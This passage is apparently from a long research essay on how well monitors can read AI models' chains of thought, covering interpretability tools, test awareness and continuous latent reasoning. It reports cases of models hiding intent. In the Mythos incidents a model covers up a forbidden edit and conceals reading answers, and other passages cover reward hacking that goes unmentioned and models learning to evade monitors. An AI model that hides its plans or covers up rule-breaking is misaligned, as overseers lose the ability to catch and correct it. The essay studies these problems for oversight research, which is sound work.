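| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | None: the model still spots a French sentence |

The same word was readable in all four cases, but it affected the answer in only two. The model must have used some other representation of Spanish to continue the passage. The results were similar across eight passages. An overseer who sees "deceive" or "test" in a lens therefore can't tell from the word alone whether it affects what the model does next.

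A model can also use information that a lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters the lines had, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines.

The vocabulary also limits what the basic Jacobian lens can show. If a model writes 22 as two separate digits, the lens has no single word for twenty-two, even if the model has a direction for it. The part of the hidden states that the lens can express with a few words never accounts for more than 10% of their variance. Much of the rest appears to be grammar and other bookkeeping, but finding nothing with the lens is weak evidence that a model isn't working on anything.

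Verbalisers sometimes make the opposite error and invent things. One produced the false claim that a text on Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the input text. An overseer is more interested in claims about what the model believes or plans, which nobody can look up. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so its description of a hidden state may include conclusions that the model under study never drew.

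### Adding internal evidence to text monitoring

Training models to write down everything they compute can't fully avoid these difficulties, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first token. If it already has an answer by then, making it write a chain of thought may only produce an explanation that played no part in reaching the answer. Overseers need internal tools to learn about this kind of computation, even though the present ones are unreliable.

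The tools need very different amounts of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing one layer at every position of a 20,000-token chain would take 10 million tokens. A Jacobian lens needs only a few matrix multiplications per hidden state, and the reviewer found that ten short prompts were enough to fit one. A company could run probes or a lens widely and use the verbaliser only on passages that look suspicious.

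The reviewer expects the Jacobian lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, with many misses and false alarms. The verbaliser has already worked well in that role. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts in English. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later confirmed this by finding training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

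Fraser-Taliente's team compared the output of such a tool with the model's text, looking for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and marked the response as aware if any of the tool's 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests, which suggests a background rate of about 4%. They marked more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text.

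Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate at which the verbaliser described the model as aware of a test, and steering the model towards or away from representing a test moved the rate in the expected direction. These results make it unlikely that the verbaliser was producing these descriptions at random. But a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time, and some descriptions may only reflect recognition of a familiar exam format.

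In one evaluation, which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's text mentioned being tested more often than the verbaliser's descriptions did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant passage. But even when the researchers checked tokens right next to a sentence in which the model said it suspected a test, the descriptions didn't mention one.

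## Whether the missing information includes the model's intent

An overseer can ignore most of what a model leaves out of its text, such as "spider" appearing in the middle layers on the way to "8". But the omission matters a great deal if a coding agent plans to edit a failing test and writes only about repairing the program.

Intent here means an aim or plan that helps cause an action and that an overseer would want to know about. The model need not be conscious or want anything. If researchers removed the plan from the model's computation and the model still acted the same way, the plan wasn't the intent behind the action. UK AISI lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. An agent might delete a log by mistake or to hide what it did, and the deletion looks the same either way. An overseer needs to know the plan to tell the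 two apart. Korbak and colleagues present written reasoning as a chance to look for "the intent to misbehave".

A plan can be missing from the text for three reasons:

- The plan takes so few steps that the model can form it in its layers, and nothing forces it into the text.
- The model would normally write the plan down, but training, or a sign that someone is reading, has made it less likely to.
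- The model does write the plan down, but in words that no longer have their ordinary meaning.

Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy, and none is a shortage of capacity. A company might be able to change its training so that it stops driving plans out of the text, but that won't make a model write down a plan it can form in a single pass. A better monitor might decode drifted words, but it can't recover a plan that left no trace in the text. A single transcript rarely shows which reason applies, so researchers have to compare transcripts, for example from the same model before and after training.

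### How often the text gives the plan away

In early 2025, reasoning models often wrote out their plans in full. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from that March, reported that a frontier model commonly stated that it intended to subvert a task and explained how. When prompted to act as a monitor, GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

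That December OpenAI published a broader set of tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of three kinds:

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and see whether its behaviour changes | Evidence of what changed the behaviour |
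| Process | Set a problem that has only a few valid solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Measure a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats | Whether the output has that property |

The intervention tests come closest to measuring intent as defined above, because the researchers introduced the cause themselves and so know what it was. A monitor can pass an outcome test by noticing that the model is going to cheat in its code, without learning why.

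OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases a monitor flags by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and outputs. Extra reasoning by the monitors also helped more when they could read the chain of thought. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a set of ethical judgements that OpenAI used to test whether a model's reasoning shows that it is agreeing with a user to please them. Choosing between two verdicts takes little reasoning, so the model may not have needed to write down what influenced its choice.

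OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs, where it rose in the early steps and then stayed about the same. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, and linked the improvement to lower entropy, as the models' patterns became narrower and more predictable. Monitorability therefore rose while the text carried fewer bits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bandwidth limits an overseer. The paper also found that harder tasks consistently had lower monitorability, which counts against the argument from necessity. A hard problem may force a model to write more, but a monitor may also find that writing harder to follow.

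OpenAI studied the effect of size by training models whose pre-training compute spanned a factor of about 100, giving them all the same reinforcement learning tasks, and comparing them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model means using more compute and accepting slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". This result is what we would expect if shallower models have to pass more of their work through text. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend.

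The researchers could also get more information from a model after it had answered by keeping its original reasoning in place and asking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning about these questions, and gained less when they saw only its answers. Models apparently disclosed less to the user than in their reasoning. Some of the extra information may have been in the hidden states all along, but the model could also have inferred it by rereading its own transcript, as an outsider would.

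These results cover models up to GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable, as mentioned earlier. According to its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That combination is hard to measure, because testing whether monitors catch misbehaviour requires examples of misbehaviour.

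### What Claude Mythos Preview left unwritten

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking skills. Part of the system card describes cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. The news site Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts several incidents for which Anthropic's researchers compared what the model wrote with what their internal tools found.

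In one case, the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission to edit something off limits. It then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Internal features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and a verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

In another case, the model came across the answer to a numerical problem in a database that it wasn't supposed to read. It didn't admit this, and gave a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". The verbaliser's description was "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability".

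In a third incident, a user asked for code changes that required deleting files but forgot to give the model a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active.

Only the first two incidents are good candidates for hidden intent. In both, the internal tools suggested a purpose that would change how an overseer treated the action. An overseer who saw the code disappear and read the comment about tidying might have let it pass. Emptying the files, however, served an aim that the user had stated, and a sign that the model recognised a transgression isn't evidence of a plan.

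Even there, the verbaliser may have added the conclusion that the agent was trying to avoid detection, since any alert reader might guess the same of an agent that removes the traces of a forbidden edit. The active features make that addition less likely. But to show that the plan caused the cleanup, researchers would have to suppress the plan inside the model and see whether the cleanup still happened, much as the spider experiment changed the answer by swapping one animal for another.

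If the model was planning in these cases, its plans were short. Calling a deletion "tidying" doesn't require elaborate reasoning, so these cases don't contradict the depth argument, which implies only that long plans leave something in the text. *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic, says the incidents generally came from reckless attempts to complete a difficult task, and that the apparent cover-ups were rare and happened with earlier versions of the model. According to Transformer, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was using unwanted means to try to do what the user had asked, and had no unrelated hidden goal.

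Anthropic's tools also indicated that the model suspected a test, without writing so, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. A suspicion isn't itself an aim, but it becomes part of one if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking. An overseer can't tell whether this is happening if the text is the same either way. The problem continued in a later model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic found didn't always write down its awareness of tests or grading. Anthropic also found that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals while internally aware of the transgression.

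Jordan Taylor, one of the researchers behind UK AISI's work on monitorability, writes in a personal note that overseers today can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, for example through their reasoning or because the AIs admit it. Taylor adds that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is to come.

### Training that drives the plan out of the text

The Mythos incidents don't show whether the model had learned to keep its plans out of the text or had no need to write them. A small training run at Google comes much closer to isolating the effect of training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage on what happens when training puts pressure on a model's thoughts as well as its output. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any production model's training.

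Over the run, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the text. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If there were 100 hacks at the start, the 26% rise would bring them to 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while those mentioned in the text would fall only from 89 to 80. Nearly all the change was new cheating that went unmentioned. An overseer who tracked cheating by counting hacking words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

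The bottleneck can't explain this. The model sampled from the same vocabulary at the end of the run as at the start, when it mentioned nearly nine hacks in ten, so each token could carry as much information as before. Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the thoughts. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, although it could practise its hacks just as much. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that the cause was the pressure on the thoughts, rather than practice turning the hacks into habits that needed no written reasoning.

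A small amount of training pressure on the chain of thought may do little harm. OpenAI investigated after discovering that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some of its models, and it concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

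Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which training on outputs alone can change what a model writes beforehand. Suppose that training penalises the coding agent whenever its final code contains an edited test. First, the agent learns to produce innocent-looking code, and its reasoning can come to look innocent too, because the same parameters produce both. Second, an agent that has written "I'll edit the test" is more likely to edit it and be penalised. Reinforcement learning then makes the whole sequence less likely, including the sentence that revealed the plan. The paper offers a countermeasure for each effect.

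Even a routine technical setting can have this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated earlier research on reward hacking with open models. The replication added a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model's token probabilities close to those it had before training. The model still learned to hack, but wrote as if it were really solving the problem. This is probably because the original model would have written an honest attempt, so the penalty discouraged open talk of cheating while the reward still encouraged cheating. Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning could become misleading when no part of the training targeted it.

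None of this requires the model to decide to hide anything. To hide something deliberately, a model would need to be able to keep chosen content out of its reasoning. A benchmark called CoTControl measures this ability. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on it than any current model, and that Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro when Google released it, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. UK AISI's tests, described earlier, show this ability growing over successive models.

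Gemini 4 Argon can suppress information in its reasoning when instructed to, but it generally writes its reasoning out. This openness depends on the model's tendencies, and the small training run shows how quickly training can change them.

### Words that no longer mean what they say

If a model's words drifted from their usual meanings, a monitor could miss a plan that is present in the text. For example, over a long training run, the coding agent might come to write "tidy the harness" whenever it was about to edit a test. A monitor that interpreted the phrase as ordinary English would mistake it for housekeeping.

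A plausible cause is training that rewards reasoning only for leading to a good answer, which leaves nothing to keep the words close to their ordinary use. OpenAI mentions random drift during reinforcement learning as one way monitorability could decline. Grading the reasoning for readability might prevent this drift, but it would apply the kind of pressure that led the model in Google's run to hack without mentioning it in its reasoning.

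Odd wording has turned up in the reasoning of OpenAI's models. In one sample that OpenAI published, a model has been told not to write code. It considers writing some anyway, since there is no penalty and perhaps nobody can know. Then it adds "They can inspect vantage of conversation", realises that its use of code would be visible, and decides to obey. A reader can work out roughly what "vantage" means here, and the model's willingness to break the rule if nobody would notice is clear. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* mentions a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 produced gibberish in its reasoning, though according to the post, models still mostly reason in a way people can understand.

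These examples are weak evidence that drift conceals intent. A strange word may be a harmless quirk, and gibberish may be noise that the model doesn't use. To show that drift conceals intent, researchers would have to find a word that the model consistently used in a new sense, and show that it caused a competent monitor to misread the model's plan. So far, drift looks like much less of a threat to oversight than plans that never appear in the text. But it could become serious without much warning, because a fluent sentence would give no sign that the monitor had misread it.

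### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Training might also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. In the notation used earlier, this is the mutual information $I(O;C \mid x)$. The method needs no labels for good and bad behaviour. It also needs no monitor, so the model gets no information about a particular monitor that would help it learn to fool that monitor.

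For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $c_1, \dots, c_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own chain with how likely it is, on average, after any of them:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, c_k)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the output, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens.

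Suppose the coding agent writes four chains for the same task, and one of them ends in an edited test. That output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, for an average of 0.3. The bracketed term is then log₂(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. It would be zero if the chain were so vague that the edit was equally likely after all four. The average always includes the output's own chain, so the ratio can't exceed $n$, and with four chains the term can't exceed two bits. That is enough to capture the agent's choice between two plans, but measuring a detailed scheme in full would take many more chains.

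This reward has a loophole. The agent could open its reasoning with "Okay" whenever it was going to edit the test and with "Right" whenever it wasn't, and the mutual information would be as high as if it had stated its intent. To discourage this, the researchers add a penalty based on what the model does after a given chain. If the original model wouldn't usually edit the test after reasoning that began with "Okay", the new model loses reward for doing so. The method also concentrates on the least informative 75% of chains, because otherwise the average could rise through chains that were already clear.

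The researchers tried the new training on three models whose reasoning they had first made worse. One was gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to reason briefly. That lowered its score for complete and readable reasoning on a set of science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems it recovered only 24% of the loss.

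The other two tests bear more directly on intent. One used a small Qwen model trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. It often hard-coded the expected answers and failed a hidden test. The other used a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on invented documents. These taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor and the threat of shutdown. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, but the model kept denying defects and made its strategy harder to read. A model can apparently learn to write less openly just from documents about monitors.

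| | Before the new training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: other programs that the monitor wrongly flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer service: replies that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer service: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of how much gets past the monitor. In the coding test, undetected cheating falls from about 85 programs in 100 to about 17. In customer service, undetected denials fall from about 34 in 100 to fewer than 2.

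Much of this improvement comes from better behaviour, not franker reasoning. Anwar and colleagues distinguish replacement, where the model reasons differently and so acts differently, from revelation, where it acts as before but says what it is doing. When they gave the old coding model's reasoning to the new model, and the reverse, they found that the rise in correct programs came mainly from reasoning that the old model would also have turned into correct code. Replacement is good for users, but an overseer learns nothing from it about the plans that remain. The higher detection rates are the relevant result here, though the monitor still missed more than six cheats in ten in the coding test.

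Longer reasoning doesn't account for the gains. When the researchers rewarded a coding model only for writing more, its reasoning became nearly as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. The models also weren't mainly copying their answers into their reasoning, since deleting the copied parts hardly affected the scores. The reasoning also became more accurate. Before the new training, the coding model often described a general solution and then hard-coded the answers. Afterwards, its description more often matched the program.

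The method also helped with a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor had to predict from a partial chain of thought whether the reply would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose from 64% to 75%. A probe on the hidden states improved from 71% to 80%, and the reasoning got shorter.

This kind of training could help even with plans so short that the model doesn't need to write them down, because it rewards text that predicts the output even if the model didn't need the text to produce that output. It is less suited to vocabulary that has already drifted, because the penalty keeps the meaning of each chain close to what it was when the new training began. If the agent already wrote "tidy the harness" to mean editing a test, the penalty would tend to preserve that usage.

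The reward also gives the model little reason to mention a habit, because it counts only information that the prompt doesn't already provide to someone who knows the model. If the coding agent edits the test half the time on a certain kind of task, its choice carries one bit of information, and the reward encourages the agent to reveal it. If the agent edits the test 99% of the time, the choice carries only 0.08 bits. Yet an overseer who had never seen this agent before would most want to know about that habit.

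Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that actively tried to evade monitoring, and they expect this question to matter more as models get better at working without a chain of thought. They found no meaningful change in how well the compressed model could control its reasoning, so the training neither improved nor removed its ability to leave things out selectively.

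## Replacing the sampled token with a continuous vector

Training can make a chain of thought more or less transparent, but as long as a model samples tokens, a long enough plan must affect the text. A developer can remove the sampling step by feeding a hidden state straight back to the model as its next input. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought. In published experiments, continuous thoughts have worked well mainly on short problems, and some models that learned to produce them turned out not to need them.

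### How Coconut skips sampling

The best-known method is Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model reads a question as usual, and a marker after the question switches it to latent mode. The program that runs the model then stops drawing tokens. It takes the final hidden state at the current position, after the usual rescaling, and puts it where the next token's embedding would normally go. In the notation used earlier,

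$$h_L(t) \rightarrow \text{token} \rightarrow h_0(t+1) \quad\text{becomes}\quad h_L(t) \rightarrow h_0(t+1)$$

After a set number of vectors, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes its answer. The researchers also tried having a small classifier decide when to switch back, and this worked about as well.

A pre-trained model has never received vectors like these, so Coconut introduces them in stages. Suppose a training example has a question, three written steps and an answer. The model first trains on the whole text. In the next stage, one or two vectors replace the first written step, and the model learns to write the other two steps and the answer. Then vectors replace the second step as well, and so on until only the question, the vectors and the answer remain. Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so a vector has to help the model produce that text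 but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced. Because no token is sampled between passes, training can also adjust each vector directly to suit the passes after it.

Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a very small model that was already old. GSM8k consists of school maths problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles with invented words ("Every sterpus is a zumpus"), and the ProsQA puzzles have more dead ends.

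| What comes between question and answer | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Blank filler tokens, with the same staged training | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, with the same staged training | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts, without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Nothing, without the stages | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

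Coconut is best known for scoring 97.0% on ProsQA, but the vectors contributed almost nothing to that score. A model that went through the same training stages but answered immediately, without the vectors, scored 95.5%. The results on GSM8k, a maths benchmark, are better evidence that the vectors do something. There they beat filler tokens, which add no serial depth, by 10 points. They scored well below written reasoning but used about a third as many steps.

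### What happens to hidden depth

With continuous thoughts, a result from a late layer can return to the first layer without any text. If a model produces $k$ vectors in a row, it makes $k+1$ passes between one readable token and the next, so

$$\text{hidden depth} \approx (k+1) \times \text{depth of one pass}$$

For all but the smallest $k$, this amounts to multiplying the hidden depth by about $k$. Counting five large operations per layer, as before, gives:

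| Model | Vectors in a row | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 6 | 420 |
| 94 layers | 0 | 470 |
| 94 layers | 6 | 3,290 |
| 94 layers | 1,000 | about 470,000 |

The GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained on maths used six vectors, and therefore had slightly less hidden depth than one ordinary pass of a 94-layer model. With the same method, the 94-layer model would exceed the limit of 100,000 operations in Roger's test for text bottlenecks at a little over 200 vectors.

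Many of these methods fix the number of vectors before training, so the developer can report a maximum depth. If the model determines when to stop, there is no maximum unless the developer sets one.

### Mixtures of tokens and distilled reasoning

Soft Thinking is a variant that needs no training. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) explain it in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, which tests several of these methods. The model computes its probabilities as usual, but instead of drawing one token, the program averages the embeddings of the candidates, weighted by probability:

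$$\tilde e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

For the four tokens in the temperature table at the start, with T = 1, the next input would be a mixture of embeddings, with 64.4% "so", 23.7% "but", 8.7% "wait" and 3.2% "stop". Such a mixture stays within the range of the model's embeddings, whereas a Coconut vector can be any output of the last layer.

Another variant, CODI, distils written reasoning into vectors. Yerram, He and Choi (2026) describe it in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*. A teacher learns to write out its reasoning before the answer, and a student learns to reach the same answer after a fixed number of vectors, often six. (The same network can play both roles.) Besides rewarding correct answers, training compares the two at the last token before the answer and pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's in all $L$ layers:

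$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left| h_\ell^{\text{teacher}} - h_\ell^{\text{student}} \right|$$

The student has to end up in roughly the state that writing would have produced, but the steps it takes to get there are unconstrained. This avoids Coconut's stages and works better. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that CODI on GPT-2 matched written reasoning on school maths, with both scoring 43.6%. They also raised Coconut's score from 34% to 41% by mixing examples from earlier stages into the later ones, so that the model didn't lose the correspondence between vectors and written steps.

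### Many paths in one vector

The most ambitious claim for continuous thoughts is that one vector can hold several candidate lines of reasoning at once, which researchers call superposition. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for graph search. In this task, the model receives a list of one-way links between nodes and must determine which of two target nodes is reachable from a starting node.

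They construct a transformer with only two layers whose vector after $c$ steps is

$$z_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{R}_c|}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{R}_c} u_v$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. In words, the vector is an equal blend of every node reached so far. Take a graph with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, and ask whether A leads to F or to H:

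| Vector steps | Nodes in the blend | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

At each step, attention finds every link that starts at a node in the blend and adds the node at its other end. The feed-forward block then removes noise and makes the weights equal. After three steps, the vector's overlap is 0.41 with F's embedding and 0 with H's, so the model answers F. A model that writes one node at a time has to choose between B and C first. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to backtrack or give a wrong answer.

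The number of vector steps needed is at most the graph's diameter, which Zhu and colleagues define as the length of the longest path between two nodes. The best result they knew of for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in text needs on the order of $n^2$ tokens for $n$ nodes. Nobody has proved that text needs that many, so the theorem doesn't establish a strict advantage for vectors. The construction also gives every vocabulary entry a direction at right angles to all the others, so the vectors must have more dimensions than the vocabulary has entries. Real models have far fewer dimensions, although directions that are only nearly at right angles can be enough.

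Still, a token's low capacity could limit a model on this task, because a token can represent only one node and a vector can represent dozens.

The researchers then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles of three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it got nearly all of them right. With written reasoning, the same model got about 75% right and a 12-layer model got 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favours continuous thoughts, because the written examples showed only the correct path and so didn't teach the text models to write out a search.

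The vector model learned to spread its attention even though it was trained only on the correct path. At the first step, links from reachable nodes got an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for the others. By the fourth step, the scores were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct path got 2.23, so the model had largely narrowed its search. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified two-layer model. The quantity that governs how strongly the model follows local links stays bounded during training, which keeps the model from concentrating entirely on one route.

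### Superposition outside the toy models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in three settings, and found it only in the one closest to the theorem.

The first test applied Soft Thinking to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained only on ordinary text. If the model kept several options open, the logit lens should have shown more uncertainty in its layers than with sampled tokens, but the results were nearly identical. Replacing a mixture with its single most likely token also changed the hidden states very little (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). The model usually had little to hold in superposition, because the entropy of the mixing weights averaged only about 0.26 bits. When the weights did spread out, they were often split among prepositions or punctuation marks rather than tokens leading to different ways of solving the problem.

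Even an equal blend of several random tokens collapsed towards one prediction in the last layers of a smaller pre-trained model, but not in a copy with random parameters. The researchers conclude that training a model to predict one next token at a time teaches it to commit to a single prediction.

For the second setting they fine-tuned a pre-trained GPT-2 with Coconut's method on ProsQA. In the third they trained models of different depths from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles. They then tested each model with and without its vectors:

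| Model | With vectors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained GPT-2, 12 layers | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 80.7% | 62.8% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 61.6% | 63.0% |

The pre-trained model found a shortcut within a single pass, and its vectors favoured the final answer from the first one onward. In the two-layer and four-layer models, the vectors favoured the correct next node, and in the two-layer model they clearly kept some probability on its neighbours, much as Zhu and colleagues describe. The scores of 13.8% and 16.0% probably overstate how much these models depended on the vectors. Guessing between two candidates would have scored about 50%, but these models had never been trained to answer without vectors and may often have named neither candidate.

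The pattern is consistent with the models' differences in serial depth. A two-layer model can't trace four links in one pass, so it has to use its vectors. A deeper model can do more of the steps within its layers or learn a cruder rule.

Cui and colleagues asked a related question about four methods on school maths and ProsQA. Coconut and CODI supervise their vectors weakly, mostly through the final answer. SIM-CoT also requires that a decoder can recover each written step from its vector, and CoLaR ties each vector to the average of a few written tokens. To see how much each model relied on its reasoning, the researchers added very strong random noise just before the answer. These are the results for a Llama model with about a billion parameters:

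| Method | Maths, clean | Maths, with noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

The noise barely changed accuracy on ProsQA for three of the four models. On maths, all four lost a good deal of accuracy, and the weakly supervised ones lost least. The contrast with written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise that large may simply have broken the text model's ability to produce an answer. But a gentler test supports the main finding, since CODI still solved around 30% of the maths problems with no vectors at all.

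The same team tested whether Coconut searches many paths in parallel. They had an improved version, built on GPT-2, take some reasoning steps in vectors, then switched it to text and sampled 100 continuations. The continuations contained an average of 18.8 different next steps after one vector step, against 3.7 after one written step, so the vectors left more options open. But the number peaked at 20.4 after two vector steps and fell to 15.8 after five. A full parallel search should keep adding options, so the model seems to discard some paths early.

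After five vector steps, at least one of the 100 samples was correct for 69% of problems, compared with 44% with text. But the most common answer was correct for 39% of problems with vectors and 44% with text, so the variety did not improve the final answers. An imprecise vector would also produce many different continuations, so some of the variety may come from imprecision rather than search.

Cui and colleagues see a trade-off in which strong supervision discourages shortcuts but leaves room for fewer alternatives. Their GPT-2 results support this, since CoLaR produced 3.2 different final answers and Coconut produced 15.8. The trade-off is much less clear on Llama, where CoLaR produced slightly more variety than CODI.

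Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) propose a different trade-off in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They argue that exact calculation requires a model to be certain at each step, while exploration requires it to stay uncertain, and that this explains why Coconut scored 97% on ProsQA but only 34% on maths. Their explanation is plausible for calculation, but for exploration it is hard to reconcile with the model that scored 95.5% on ProsQA without continuous vectors.

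### Facts that fade from step to step

A continuous thought also has to preserve what the model has already worked out. In slides for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Farhan, Chaudary and colleagues report that each pass in Coconut overwrites intermediate results from the previous one, and that 87% of the information was lost by the sixth pass (*Why limit the Residual Stream to Layers and not Tokens?*). On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Coconut answered 10.4% of questions exactly right, compared with 11.0% for written reasoning.

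The proposed remedy is a separate memory that persists across passes, with learned gates that control what the model writes, keeps and reads. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points on school maths, 3.6 on HotpotQA and 4.0 on ProsQA. Most of the benefit came from storing facts early, since blocking new entries after the second pass lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. These results come from GPT-2 with a single training run per test, so differences of this size could change with another run. Still, they fit the earlier point that small errors can build up when a model feeds vectors back directly.

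### Longer problems

School maths problems take few steps. Yerram and colleagues checked what happens as the written reasoning that the vectors replace gets longer, again with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. Besides CODI, they tested a method of their own, C-MTP, which feeds the model the average embedding of every two tokens:

| Reasoning in the training examples | Average length when written | Written | CODI | C-MTP |
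|---|---|---|---|---|
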